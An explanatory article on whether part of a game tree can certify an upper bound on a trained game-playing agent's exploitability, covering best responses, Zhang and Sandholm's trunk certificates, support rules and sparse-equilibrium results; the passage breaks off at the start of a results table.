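# Can a small part of a game tree show that a trained game-playing agent is hard to exploit?

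## What is exploitability, and what would an audit have to show?

The exploitability of a strategy is how far its result against the most damaging possible opponent falls below what perfect play would earn. Researchers apply the idea mainly to computer programs that play two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, such as poker and Go. Because exploitability measures the worst case, a program can beat every person and program it meets and still be highly exploitable if some line of play would defeat it.

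A computer can calculate exploitability exactly for a small game by going through every position. Poker and Go as people play them are mostly too big for that, and many war games and financial simulations exist only as simulators, with no list of positions. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, showed that examining part of a game is sometimes enough to put an upper limit on exploitability. Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, did this using only the ability to play the game from the start. Their algorithms construct strategies along with the guarantee, whereas someone auditing a trained agent (a program that has learned how to play and no longer changes) is given the strategy and only has to determine how badly it could lose.

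### Games, strategies and best responses

An extensive-form game is a game written as a tree. Each node is a position, the branches leaving it are the moves available there, and each leaf is a finished game with a payoff. At some nodes a player chooses the move, and at others, such as a deal of cards or a roll of dice, the move is random with fixed probabilities. The game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains the other loses, so each leaf only needs to list the agent's payoff.

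A poker player cannot see her opponent's cards, so many nodes look the same to her. An information set is a group of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart. A strategy gives the probability of each action at each of a player's information sets, so the player uses the same probabilities at every node in a set. Let x be the agent's strategy, y the opponent's strategy, and u(x, y) the agent's expected payoff when they play these strategies.

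The opponent's best response to x is the y that makes u(x, y) as small as possible. The game value v is what the agent can expect when both sides play optimally:

v = max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y))

Because the two expressions are equal, the agent has a strategy that earns at least v on average against anybody, and the opponent has one that holds any agent to v. A pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone is a Nash equilibrium, and in a two-player zero-sum game every equilibrium pays v. Exploitability is then the shortfall, as Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define it:

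exploitability of x = v − (min over y of u(x, y))

In matching pennies, a game small enough to solve by hand, the agent and the opponent each put down a coin without seeing the other's. The agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the game tree, the agent moves first and the opponent moves second, at one of two nodes that form a single information set. If the opponent could see the agent's coin, there would be two information sets, the opponent would win every game, and v would be −1. With the coins hidden, either side can secure an average of 0 by playing heads with probability 1/2, so v = 0.

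Now suppose the agent plays heads 60% of the time. It earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a game against an opponent who always plays heads, 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 against one who always plays tails, and something in between against one who mixes the two. The opponent's best response is therefore to always play tails, and the agent's exploitability is 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2. An agent that always plays heads has an exploitability of 1, the maximum in this game.

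The opponent's strategy has an exploitability too. If the opponent plays heads 70% of the time, an agent that always plays heads would win 0.4 a game, which is 0.4 more than v. The equilibrium gap of a pair of strategies is the sum of the two exploitabilities, here 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In the sum v cancels:

equilibrium gap of (x, y) = (max over x′ of u(x′, y)) − (min over y′ of u(x, y′))

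This is convenient because nobody knows v for most large games. For an audit, though, the gap gives only an upper bound on the agent's own exploitability, since neither player's exploitability can be negative. That bound may be loose. In this example it is 0.6, while the agent's exploitability is 0.2.

When v is unknown, one option is to have the agent play both seats in turn. Johanson and colleagues do this for poker, where the value of a pair of games with the seats swapped is zero by symmetry. Ignoring the seats can be very misleading. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) calculated a value of 1 for the first player in 3×3 Dark Hex, a small connection game with hidden moves. This means the first player wins every game under optimal play, so an agent that always loses from the second seat is no more exploitable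 there than an optimal player.

Published figures also need care because authors scale them differently. Rudolph and colleagues use "exploitability" for half the equilibrium gap, while *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) reports the whole gap as NashConv. For the pennies players above, these conventions give 0.3 and 0.6, but the agent's own share of the gap is 0.2.

### Why a fixed agent leaves a one-player problem

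Once the agent's strategy is fixed, each of its moves has a set probability, like a dice roll, and only the opponent has decisions left to make. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses this to turn the search for a best response into an ordinary one-player learning task. The auditor only has to find the best response to this one agent, not solve the game, at least if the auditor knows v or can swap the seats.

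Given the full tree, calculating what the best response earns is mechanical. For each leaf, the algorithm multiplies the opponent's payoff by the probability that chance and the agent together allow play to reach it. It adds up these products over the leaves that the opponent cannot tell apart. It then works backwards through the opponent's decisions, choosing the action with the highest total at each information set. The total at the root is what the best response earns.

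Exploitability is hard to calculate exactly in large games. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a poker variant with fixed bet sizes, has about 9.17 × 10^17 states, and Johanson and colleagues estimated that visiting each one once would take ten years at three billion states a second. They avoided this by reusing calculations across hands that look the same to an observer who can't see the private cards, and by exploiting regularities in poker. They measured more than three dozen strategies using ten years of processor time in total. Rudolph and colleagues can now do the exact calculation in under two minutes for five games, the largest with about 29 billion states. The no-limit version of two-player Texas hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, which is too many to walk through.

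### "At least this exploitable" and "at most this exploitable"

An audit can try to establish a floor under the agent's exploitability or a ceiling over it. The definition makes these very different undertakings. For any opponent y whatsoever,

exploitability of x ≥ v − u(x, y)

so a single successful opponent proves a floor. The auditor needs to play enough games to be confident of the average result, and needs a usable figure for v, but need not understand why the opponent wins or whether a better one exists. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built their method on this fact. Their attacker, which they call local best response, looks only one action ahead and assumes that no one bets afterwards. That is a crude way to play poker. But it is legal poker, so in expectation it cannot win more than the worst-case opponent would, and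 whatever it does win counts.

A ceiling on exploitability must hold against every opponent: u(x, y) ≥ v − ε for all y, where ε is the maximum loss the auditor is prepared to guarantee. No number of failed attacks can prove this. Lisý and Bowling tested one program that tracked the cards exactly but considered only a few bet sizes. The attacker, restricted to the same bets, lost 536 mBB per hand to it (an mBB is a thousandth of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). A true best response with those same bets would have won 90. An auditor who took the attacker's loss as a sign of safety would have been wrong, and could not have known it from that result. Opponents trained against the agent can also miss its weaknesses, so Holeček and Lisý call the figures they get from such opponents a lower bound for a given training budget.

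Upper bounds on exploitability exist for some serious games. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes limit hold'em as "essentially weakly solved". This description is based on an exact best-response calculation, and teaching slides from Swarthmore College give the resulting exploitability as below one mBB per game. The bound holds against every possible opponent, but finding it required the complete rules and a computation over the whole game. Zhang and Sandholm proposed an alternative called a certificate, which replaces the unexplored parts of the tree with limits on their possible payoffs.

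### What a win record leaves out

Most claims about strong agents rest on neither kind of bound. For example, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game, won 946 of 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped its deployment. The paper calls the agent superhuman in the sense of those records. That seems fair as a claim about the players on that ladder, but the record is weak evidence about the worst case. When an agent earns more than v against an opponent, the lower bound v − u(x, y) is negative, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative. The record also gives no upper bound unless the best response happened to be among the players.

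The pennies agent is a simple example of the same point. Its flaw looks like a strength against the opponent who plays heads 70% of the time, because the agent earns 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08 a game, more than a perfect player would.

Testing an agent against stronger opponents does not necessarily reveal how exploitable it is. A perfect matching pennies player earns exactly 0 on average against every agent, because its strategy avoids losses without punishing mistakes. Timbers and colleagues measured a similar effect in Leduc poker, a toy game with a handful of cards. An agent trained with a standard learning method lost 0.72 a game to a near-equilibrium opponent. Best responses would have won 2.39 a game from it, averaged over the two seats, which made it slightly more exploitable than an agent choosing its actions at random.

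The discrepancy is larger in full-sized poker. The three best programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition finished within 24 mBB per hand of one another. Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed programs, along with two older ones, and found that each lost more than 3,180 mBB per hand to their simple attacker. A player who immediately folds every hand loses only 750. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that human amateurs can beat but that won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman Go program. These results suggest that a program can lose to players weaker than those it beats, so its win record may be a poor guide to how exploitable it is.

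Exploitability does not reliably measure playing strength. Johanson and colleagues found that poker programs with a better worst case did not always do better in tournaments. Timbers and colleagues point out that an excellent chess program with one losing line that an opponent can repeat is as exploitable as a program that resigns on the first move, because both lose every game to their best response. Treating the two programs as equal is absurd for someone choosing a chess program, but perhaps right for someone who expects a determined adversary. Timbers and colleagues suggest also considering how much training it takes to find such a line.

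### What the auditor can see

Which of the two claims is within reach depends on the auditor's access to the game. The literature has roughly these cases:

- **Full rules.** The auditor has the whole tree, with its payoffs, information sets and chance probabilities. An exact best response is then a matter of computing power.
- **Expansion of chosen positions.** The auditor names any position by the moves that lead to it. A program returns the player to move, the legal actions, a lower and an upper bound on the payoffs still reachable, and at a chance node one sampled outcome. Zhang and Sandholm assumed this in 2020.
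- **Playthroughs only.** Every game starts at the root and runs to the end, with no jumping to a position of interest, so a rare deal turns up only as often as chance produces it. Zhang and Sandholm adopted this model in 2021 on the ground that most simulators work this way. Their version is still fairly generous, since the algorithm controls both players and gets payoff bounds at every node.

Wang and colleagues had what they call gray-box access to the agent, meaning they could feed any position to its neural network and read the output, but could not see the weights. Local best response also requires access to the agent's action probabilities. After each bet by the agent, it computes how likely the agent was to make that bet with each of the 1,326 possible private hands, then updates its estimate of the agent's cards by Bayes' rule.

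An auditor without the probabilities sees only the action the agent took. After one game of pennies, the auditor has seen heads or tails but can't tell whether the agent plays heads 60% of the time. Lisý and Bowling dealt with a program of this kind by sampling its choice several times at the same position and averaging. This works if the auditor can return to the position at will. An auditor with only playthroughs has to wait for the position to come up again.

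## How can part of a game tree vouch for a strategy?

An exact best-response calculation accounts for every possible opponent by visiting every position. Visiting them all is often unnecessary, because if one of the opponent's options is clearly worse than another, it doesn't matter exactly how much worse. Zhang and Sandholm built their 2020 certificates on this idea.

### Trunks and certificates

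A trunk is a game tree in which some positions have become leaves even though the real game continues from them. Each of these unexplored leaves has a lower bound α and an upper bound β on the agent's payoff, however the game continues. At an ordinary leaf the payoff is known, so α and β are equal. Zhang and Sandholm call any tree with such bounds a pseudogame. A pseudogame is a trunk of a particular game if it comes from cutting that game's tree short and its bounds are correct.

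The bounds need not be tight, and they can often be derived from the rules of the game without examining any continuations. In four-round Goofspiel, for example, two players bid for prizes worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. If the agent has won the first two prizes, worth 1 and 2 points, it is 3 points ahead with 7 left to play for, so its final margin must be between −4 and 10.

Let α(x, y) be the agent's expected payoff in the trunk when every unexplored leaf pays its lower bound, and β(x, y) the same when every unexplored leaf pays its upper bound. A certificate uses the worst case of the first and the best case of the second:

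α*(x) = min over y′ of α(x, y′)

β*(y) = max over x′ of β(x′, y)

So α*(x) is what the agent earns against the most damaging opponent if all the unexplored parts turn out as badly for the agent as they could. Similarly, β*(y) is the most that any agent could earn against y if they all turn out as well as they could. The trunk and the pair of strategies together form an ε-certificate if

β*(y) − α*(x) ≤ ε

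Zhang and Sandholm also define certificates for games that are not zero-sum, using ε to limit how much each player could gain separately. In a zero-sum game, an ε-certificate of this kind guarantees the condition above only with a bound of 2ε.

### A million positions and three nodes

Suppose the opponent moves first and can either end the game with a payoff of 0 or enter a subtree of a million nodes. If exploration stops after this first move, the trunk has three nodes: the root, the leaf with payoff 0, and one unexplored leaf.

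Suppose the rules guarantee that every payoff in the subtree is between 0.1 and 1. Entering the subtree would give the agent at least 0.1, so the most damaging opponent ends the game, and α*(x) = 0. Let y be the strategy of always ending the game. Every agent earns 0 against y, so β*(y) = 0 and the gap is zero. These three nodes prove that the game value is 0 and that no agent is exploitable, however badly it plays in the subtree. An agent that earns 0.1 there when it could have earned 1 has failed to punish the opponent's mistake of entering, but exploitability does not measure such failures.

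If the bounds are −1 and 1 instead, β*(y) is still 0 but α*(x) falls to −1, because the opponent might enter and win. The same trunk now leaves a gap of 1. A different choice of y would not shrink the gap, since entering with any probability can only raise β*(y). The trunk is consistent with the agent losing 1 a game and with it losing nothing, so the gap isn't evidence that the agent is exploitable.

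Exploring a little more of the tree could close the gap. Suppose the agent moves first in the subtree and can choose between a safe move that ends the game at 0.2 and a risky move that leads to everything else. The trunk now has five nodes. If the agent always takes the safe move, α*(x) = 0 and the gap is zero, with almost a million positions still unexplored. The gap stays at zero as long as the agent takes the risky move no more than one time in six. But if it takes the risky move half the time, the lower bound on its payoff after the opponent enters is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.4, and the gap is 0.4. The trunk needed therefore depends on the strategy, which is awkward for an auditor who cannot change the strategy.

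### Why the guarantee survives, and how to check it

The proof is short. Let the agent play x wherever the trunk specifies its strategy and do anything it likes elsewhere. Let y′ be any strategy for the opponent in the full game. Every payoff below an unexplored leaf is at least α, so the average payoff there is too, whatever the players do. Hence

u(x, y′) ≥ α(x, y′) ≥ α*(x)

The same reasoning with the upper bounds gives u(x′, y) ≤ β*(y) for every x′. The equilibrium gap in the full game is the highest payoff any agent can get against y minus the lowest payoff x can get against any opponent. The gap is therefore at most β*(y) − α*(x), which is at most ε.

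With hidden information, cutting the tree can leave some positions of an information set inside the trunk and others outside. The argument still works, because in the full game the opponent uses the same probabilities throughout an information set. The part of y′ inside the trunk is therefore a legal strategy there, so it is one of the strategies over which α*(x) takes the minimum.

The two inequalities also imply that the game value v lies between α*(x) and β*(y). The agent's exploitability is therefore at most β*(y) − α*(x), so the auditor doesn't need to know v to bound it.

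To check a certificate, the auditor calculates two best responses in the trunk. One is the opponent's best response to x with the lower bounds as payoffs, and the other is the agent's best response to y with the upper bounds. Each takes a single pass through the trunk, so the time is linear in the trunk's size, even if the rest of the game is infinite. Johanson and colleagues point out that the calculation can carry the probabilities of earlier actions forward instead of looking them up again at every leaf. That matters when the strategy takes up many gigabytes, and presumably also when each lookup means running a neural network.

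The check does not test the bounds. If one continuation in the supposedly safe subtree had a payoff of −1, the calculation would still give a gap of zero, and the guarantee could be false. The moves, information sets and chance probabilities in the trunk must also be correct. If the probabilities are estimated from samples, the guarantee can only hold with high probability.

Game-playing programs have long cut trees short too, but they usually put a single estimate at the cut. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) sets out to improve depth-limited search, in which a program looks a few moves ahead and then uses a value, typically from a neural network, that assumes optimal play from there on. Such a search misses any mistake that an opponent makes further down. The paper's deliberately contrived example is an opponent who hears "please let me win" and gives up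 one move beyond the search limit. An audit based on these estimates would miss the same mistakes, because it would assume good play in the parts of the tree it had not examined. Bounds allow for bad play as well, though they may be too wide to be very useful. They also avoid a problem specific to games with hidden information, where the correct value of a position depends on how the players behaved before reaching it.

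"Certificate" has other meanings in recent work. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) uses it for the result of a best-response calculation over the full tree, which the agent runs on each new strategy before playing it. In *When Are We Near Nash?* (Li and Huang, 2026), the certificate is a bound calculated from running totals that a game-solving algorithm already keeps. The computation needed to calculate the bound each time grows with the number of possible finished games. Both certificates are valid upper bounds, but neither lets the auditor leave part of the tree unexplored.

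### The best certificate for a given trunk

Anyone free to choose both strategies can find the best certificate for a trunk by solving two ordinary games. Every unexplored leaf is worth α to the agent in the pessimistic game and β in the optimistic game. The names are from the agent's point of view. Let (x₋, y₋) be an equilibrium of the pessimistic game and v₋ its value, and define (x₊, y₊) and v₊ in the same way for the optimistic game.

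The best certificate pairs the agent's strategy from the pessimistic game, x₋, with the opponent's strategy from the optimistic game, y₊, so that both players prepare for the worst. The agent then secures v₋ and the opponent holds any agent to v₊, so the gap is v₊ − v₋. No other pair can give a smaller gap, because v₋ is by definition the most an agent can secure in the pessimistic game, and v₊ is the lowest limit an opponent can enforce in the optimistic one.

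Any method for solving zero-sum games works. Zhang and Sandholm show that if the method only gets within ε′ of equilibrium in each game, the gap grows by at most 2ε′.

An auditor can choose only y. The best choice is still y₊, which doesn't depend on the agent, and the resulting bound on the agent's exploitability is v₊ − α*(x). So given a trunk, the auditor can compute the bound by solving one game and making one best-response pass. Finding a trunk that makes the bound small is harder.

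### Where to explore next

Zhang and Sandholm's 2020 algorithm builds a trunk and a pair of strategies together. It starts with only the root and repeats these steps:

1. Solve the pessimistic and optimistic games for the current trunk.
2. Form the optimistic pair (x₊, y₋), in which each player acts as if the unexplored parts will turn out in their own favour.
3. Expand every unexplored leaf that this pair reaches with positive probability, by adding the positions one move further on and their bounds.
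4. If the pair reaches no unexplored leaf, stop and return the trunk with (x₋, y₊), whose gap is then zero.

A user who would accept a gap of ε can stop as soon as v₊ − v₋ is that small.

In the million-node example with bounds of −1 and 1, an optimistic opponent enters the subtree hoping to win 1, so the algorithm explores there. With bounds of 0.1 and 1, even an optimistic opponent prefers to end the game, so the algorithm stops with three nodes.

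The reason for following the optimistic pair is the following chain of inequalities:

α(x₊, y₋) ≤ v₋ ≤ v₊ ≤ β(x₊, y₋)

The first holds because y₋ limits every agent to v₋ in the pessimistic game, and the last because x₊ secures at least v₊ in the optimistic game. The gap is therefore no larger than the difference between the two ends. That difference is the width of the bounds at each unexplored leaf times the probability that the optimistic pair reaches it, summed over all such leaves. If the pair reaches only one unexplored leaf, with probability 0.05, and its bounds are 2 apart, the gap is at most 0.1. If the gap is positive, the pair must reach at least one unexplored leaf, so the algorithm cannot get stuck.

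Zhang and Sandholm also prove a converse. If a trunk is already large enough for an exact certificate, at least one optimistic pair stays within the explored part. The solver may return a different optimistic pair, and the algorithm then explores more than it needs to, but the certificate it eventually finds is still correct. The converse does not hold if the algorithm instead expands the leaves that either player's pessimistic strategy could reach.

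The choice of solver affects how large the trunk grows, though any solver can produce a certificate from a finished trunk. Zhang and Sandholm use linear programming because it gives exact solutions that often leave many actions unused. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the iterative method behind many poker programs, typically gives every action some probability, so the optimistic pair would reach every unexplored leaf and the algorithm would expand them all.

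In games without chance or hidden information, the procedure reduces to familiar search methods. With two players, according to Zhang and Sandholm (2021), it becomes an incremental form of alpha-beta search, which chess programs use to skip moves that cannot affect the result. With one player, it becomes A*, a standard method for finding shortest routes.

In an infinite game, the algorithm can run forever even if a finite certificate exists, because it may keep following a promising line of play that never ends. To prevent this, it also expands the shallowest unexplored leaf in every round. Payoffs in an infinite game can be unbounded, as in poker with unlimited raises, where some leaves have an infinite upper bound. The linear program for the optimistic game then omits the opponent's options that might give the agent an infinite payoff. Its solution may fail to deter the opponent from choosing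 those options, so a correction step makes the agent play towards the infinite payoffs with an infinitesimal probability, which is enough to deter the opponent.

An older method, the double-oracle algorithm, also solves a small game and then enlarges it. *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (2018) describes how the algorithm searches the original game for best responses and stops when neither player can improve. The final game can be small, but the algorithm needs access to the full game to check whether it can stop. Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm calculates best responses only within the trunk.

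### Which positions can stay unexplored

Bounds make it possible to skip a subtree when its payoffs cannot change the result. Zhang and Sandholm give another reason for skipping positions, which applies even when nothing is known about the payoffs there. Suppose a pair of strategies has an equilibrium gap of at most ε in the full game. Under the support rule, a trunk is large enough to certify this pair if it contains every position that either player could reach by deviating alone while the other keeps to their strategy.

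This is because only the opponent deviates from the pair in α*(x), and only the agent does in β*(y). If neither player can reach an unexplored leaf by deviating alone, the bounds on that leaf do not affect the calculation and could even be infinite. This argument justifies leaving out only the positions that require both players to deviate.

For instance, let the agent choose one of ten moves and the opponent, having seen it, choose one of ten replies. Each of the 100 resulting positions begins a large subtree. Suppose the agent always makes the same move, and the opponent has one fixed reply to each of the ten. If only the opponent deviates from this play, it can reach ten subtrees, and if only the agent deviates, it can also reach ten. One subtree is in both groups, so the trunk needs to extend into only 19 of the 100.

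The saving depends on the agent never making the other nine moves. If it makes each of them even occasionally, the opponent can reach all 100 subtrees by deviating alone, and the support rule excludes none of them. This seriously limits the rule's use in auditing trained agents, because many neural-network policies give every legal action some probability. The rule also requires the whole tree in matching pennies, because both players use both actions at equilibrium.

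The rule gives a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. In the first million-node example, the bounds made the subtree safe to ignore even though the opponent could enter it by deviating alone. A low probability that the agent enters a subtree also helps, but only with one side of the gap. If the agent enters a subtree with probability 0.001 and the subtree's bounds are 2 apart, leaving it unexplored lowers α*(x) by at most 0.002. If the agent enters such a subtree with that probability at each of a hundred moves, the total reduction could be almost 0.2. But β*(y) allows for an agent that enters the subtree every time, so it could rise by up to 2 if the opponent's strategy y lets such an agent reach the subtree.

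Zhang and Sandholm used the support rule to trim the trunks that their algorithm found. In one poker game, this cut the trunk from 337,312 nodes to 105,769. They left open whether the smallest trunk for a given pair of strategies is easy to construct. Their own algorithm doesn't construct it, because it explores where its optimistic pair goes and certifies a strategy it computed itself. In the five-node example, it would stop at once because the safe move is good enough, but an auditor whose agent takes the risky move half the time would still have to deal with nearly a million positions.

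## Which games have small certificates?

A certificate saves work only if its trunk is much smaller than the game. Zhang and Sandholm call certificates small if their size grows no faster than N^c times some power of 1/ε, where N is the number of nodes in the game and c is a fixed number below 1. With c = 1/2, a game of a trillion nodes might need a trunk of a few million. They prove that small certificates exist for three kinds of game. In each, the players can leave most of their options unused, so the support rule keeps the trunk small.

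### Perfect information and no chance

In a game such as chess, both players see everything and nothing is random, so neither player needs to randomise. Each has an optimal strategy that picks a single move in every position. Suppose there are b moves in every position, the players alternate, and every game lasts d moves, with d even. The tree then has b^d leaves. If only the opponent deviates from optimal play, the agent makes one fixed move at each of its turns and the opponent has b options at each of theirs, so play can reach b^(d/2) leaves. The same number is within reach if only the agent deviates. One leaf, where neither deviates, is in both groups, so the trunk has

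2b^(d/2) − 1 leaves, or about 2√N.

The earlier example with 19 subtrees out of 100 is the case b = 10 and d = 2. With 35 moves per position, roughly the average in chess, and a depth of eight moves, the trunk has 3 million of the 2.25 trillion leaves.

Alpha-beta search visits only these leaves if it always tries the best move first. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, credit Knuth and Moore with proving that any fixed-depth search of a uniform tree must visit at least this many. That minimum assumes the search has no information about payoffs before it reaches a leaf. With informative bounds, fewer nodes can be enough, as the three-node certificate for a million positions showed.

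Good guesses at the best move provide much of the benefit of knowing it in advance. Plaat and colleagues measured tournament programs for chess, checkers and Othello. In deeply searched positions where one good reply was enough to end the search, the first move the program tried was good enough more than 90% of the time. Real games also differ from the uniform tree in ways that can make the minimal tree smaller. A player can choose moves that leave the other side few options, such as a series of checks. In chess, different move orders often lead to the same position, and recognising this shrank the minimal tree by a factor of four at a depth of nine moves. However, these programs stop at a fixed depth and estimate the rest, so their search trees do not certify strategies for the whole game.

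Chance reduces the saving because neither player controls it, so the trunk must include all its outcomes. If the agent, the opponent and chance take turns, each with the same number of options, a trunk for fixed strategies grows as N^(2/3) instead of √N, where N is the number of leaves. For a trillion leaves, that means about 100 million instead of a million. Even the square root can be far too large to be practical, since it would be 10^80 for a game with 10^160 decision points, like no-limit hold'em.

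### One hidden choice each

In a normal-form game, each player makes a single choice without seeing the other's. In matching pennies, for example, each player has two options. If both players have n options, there are N = n² outcomes, and optimal play may require every option.

For example, suppose the opponent secretly picks a number from 1 to 1,000, and the agent wins 1 for guessing it and 0 otherwise. At the only equilibrium, both choose uniformly at random, and v = 0.001. If the auditor knows only that payoffs are between 0 and 1, an exact certificate has to include all one million outcomes. An approximate certificate can be smaller. If the opponent picks uniformly from only the first 100 numbers, the agent can win at most 0.01 on average, and it can never earn less than 0. Pairing this opponent with an agent that always guesses 1 gives a gap of 0.01, and the support rule requires only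 100,900 outcomes.

Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, proved that every two-player normal-form game has an approximate equilibrium of this sparse kind. If payoffs are between 0 and 1, there is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε, and each player chooses uniformly from a list of

k ≥ 12 ln n / ε²

options, possibly with repeats. To get the lists, they draw k options at random from each player's equilibrium strategy. What any option earns against such a list is an average over k draws, so it is probably close to what it earns against the full equilibrium strategy. The chance of a large error falls exponentially in k, which is why keeping the error small for all n options at once costs only a factor of ln n. Since the draw succeeds with positive probability, at least one suitable pair of lists must exist. For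 zero-sum games, Lipton and colleagues credit earlier proofs to Althöfer and to Lipton and Young.

By the support rule, a certificate only has to include each player's n options against the other's k, which is about 2nk outcomes, or on the order of √N · log N / ε². A single choice among n options has no subtree to leave out, so Zhang and Sandholm split the second player's choice into two steps. The second player first decides whether to use the list, then picks an option. The trunk stops after the first step if neither player has used their list. The second player still does not see the first player's choice.

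If each player has a million options and ε = 0.1, the formula gives lists of about 16,600 options and a trunk with 3.3% of the outcomes. With ε = 0.01, it gives lists of 1.66 million options, which is more than either player has. Shorter lists may be enough in practice. *Commitment to Sparse Strategies in Two-Player Games* (2024) limits one player to a small number of pure strategies and finds that this often captures nearly 90% of the optimal value. The paper also shows that the best lists of different lengths can have no options in common, so building a list one option at a time may not find the best list.

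Some normal-form games have sparse exact equilibria too. Lipton and colleagues show that if every row of the payoff table is a combination of r basic rows, each player needs at most r + 1 options. This result does not help in the guessing game because no row there is a combination of the others.

### Several moves, but little information

Most games of interest have many moves and some hidden information. Zhang and Sandholm extend the sampling argument to such games using a number D, which measures how much the players learn during a game.

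A player's record of a game consists of the information sets she reaches and the actions she takes. A pure strategy fixes her action at every information set, so when she follows one, her record varies only with what she observes. D is the largest number of different records either player could end up with while following a single pure strategy. If neither player learns anything during the game, D = 1. If the opponent sees which of ten moves the agent made and then replies, D = 10. In the uniform tree with perfect information, D is about √N.

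Zhang and Sandholm prove that every two-player game with bounded payoffs has an ε-equilibrium in which each player mixes O((D²/ε²) · log N) pure strategies. In a uniform, alternating tree without chance, each pure strategy is compatible with about √N leaves. The support rule then gives a certificate of size

O(√N · (D²/ε²) · log N).

The proof rests on a sampling lemma that holds for any strategy x, whether or not it is part of an equilibrium, and could therefore apply to a trained agent as well. Let payoffs be between 0 and 1, and let D count only the opponent's records. Draw k pure strategies independently from x. Let x̂ be the strategy of picking one of these k at random before each game and following it to the end. If

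k ≥ (D² / 2ε²) · ln(2N/δ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, x̂ performs within ε of x against every opponent:

|u(x̂, y) − u(x, y)| ≤ ε for all y.

The proof has four steps:

1. Group the leaves by the opponent's record. For each record s, let g(s) be the amount that its leaves contribute to the agent's expected payoff if the opponent always plays towards s. When the opponent follows a pure strategy y, u(x, y) is the sum of g(s) over the records that y allows, and there are at most D of these.
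2. Replace x by one pure strategy drawn from it. The contribution of s is now a random number between 0 and 1 with mean g(s). Under x̂ the contribution is the average of k such numbers. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, gives a probability of at most 2·exp(−2kε²/D²) that it is off by ε/D or more.
3. For the chosen k, this probability is at most δ/N. There are no more than N records, so with probability at least 1 − δ every contribution is within ε/D of its true value.
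4. The payoff against a pure strategy y adds up at most D contributions, so it is off by at most D · ε/D = ε. An opponent who randomises is playing a mixture of pure strategies, and the average of errors no larger than ε is no larger than ε.

For a zero-sum game with value v, applying the lemma to an equilibrium gives a sparse strategy x̂ that earns at least v − ε against every opponent, and a sparse strategy ŷ that holds every agent to at most v + ε. The gap between the two guarantees is at most 2ε.

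The factor D² arises because each contribution must be accurate to ε/D, and halving the error of an average takes four times as many samples. As D grows, this factor quickly outweighs the saving. In a uniform tree with a trillion leaves and ε = 0.1, the lemma requires about 1,400 pure strategies per player if D = 1, and the trunk contains about 0.3% of the leaves. If D = 10, it requires 140,000 strategies per player, and the trunk contains 28% of the leaves. If D = 100, the bound is 28 times the size of the game. In general, the bound is informative only if D grows more slowly than the fourth root of N.

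In games with perfect information, D is about √N and the formula gives more than N^(3/2), yet alpha-beta search shows that about 2√N is enough. So when D is large, this argument fails to show that a small certificate exists, but the game may still have one.

Some of the loss comes from the way the proof adds up errors. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to u(x̂, y) for each pure strategy y of the opponent avoids this. A uniform tree has at most N^D such strategies, ignoring differences at positions the strategy itself rules out, so a k of roughly D · ln N / 2ε² is enough. This bound contains D instead of D² and is useful for D up to nearly √N. No argument based on D alone could extend that range much further, because Zhang and Sandholm's example of a game without small certificates has a D of about √N.

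### Public actions and private cards

Poker players see every bet and every shared card, so D is enormous and the sampling lemma is useless. But only a small number of private cards are hidden from them. Schmid, Moravcik and Hladik (2014) use this fact in *Bounding the Support Size in Extensive Form Games with Imperfect Information* to prove a limit on how many actions an exact equilibrium needs.

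The method starts from any equilibrium and takes one point in the game as it looks to an observer who cannot see the private cards. It multiplies the probability of each public action, such as a bet of a certain size, by a constant that is the same whatever cards the player holds. The constants must satisfy two sets of linear equations, which keep the player's probabilities adding up to 1 for every hand she could hold and keep the other players' expected payoffs the same for every hand they could hold. Linear equations of this sort always have a solution with no more non-zero constants than there are equations. An action whose constant is zero drops out of the strategy, and the result is still an equilibrium. Repeating this at every such point reduces the number of actions used across the whole strategy, and takes polynomial time.

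In two-player Texas hold'em each player has 1,326 possible hands, so some equilibrium uses at most 2,652 actions at each decision. The rules of the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition allowed up to 20,000. Before the first shared cards appear, many hands are equivalent and the bound falls to 338. The theorem doesn't reduce the number of actions in limit hold'em, where a player never has more than three. It also shows only that a sparse equilibrium exists, and a trained agent that sometimes uses all 20,000 actions is not playing one.

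### What the 2020 experiments found

Zhang and Sandholm ran their trunk-growing algorithm on 13 games and found a certificate with a gap of zero for each. Both sampling theorems cover only approximate equilibria, so neither implies this result.

Most of the games were versions of Goofspiel. In k-rank Goofspiel, players bid on prizes worth 1 to k, in that order, using each bid from 1 to k exactly once. They learn who won each prize but not what the other player bid. In the perfect-information version, the second player sees the first player's bid before choosing. In the random version, the prizes come up in random order. The experiments also covered a search game and three sizes of Leduc poker, in which players have one private card each, share one public card, and may raise by a fixed amount as often as they like.

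The table gives the number of nodes in each game, in the certificate that the algorithm found, and in the same certificate after trimming with the support rule.

| Game | Full game | Certificate found | After trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
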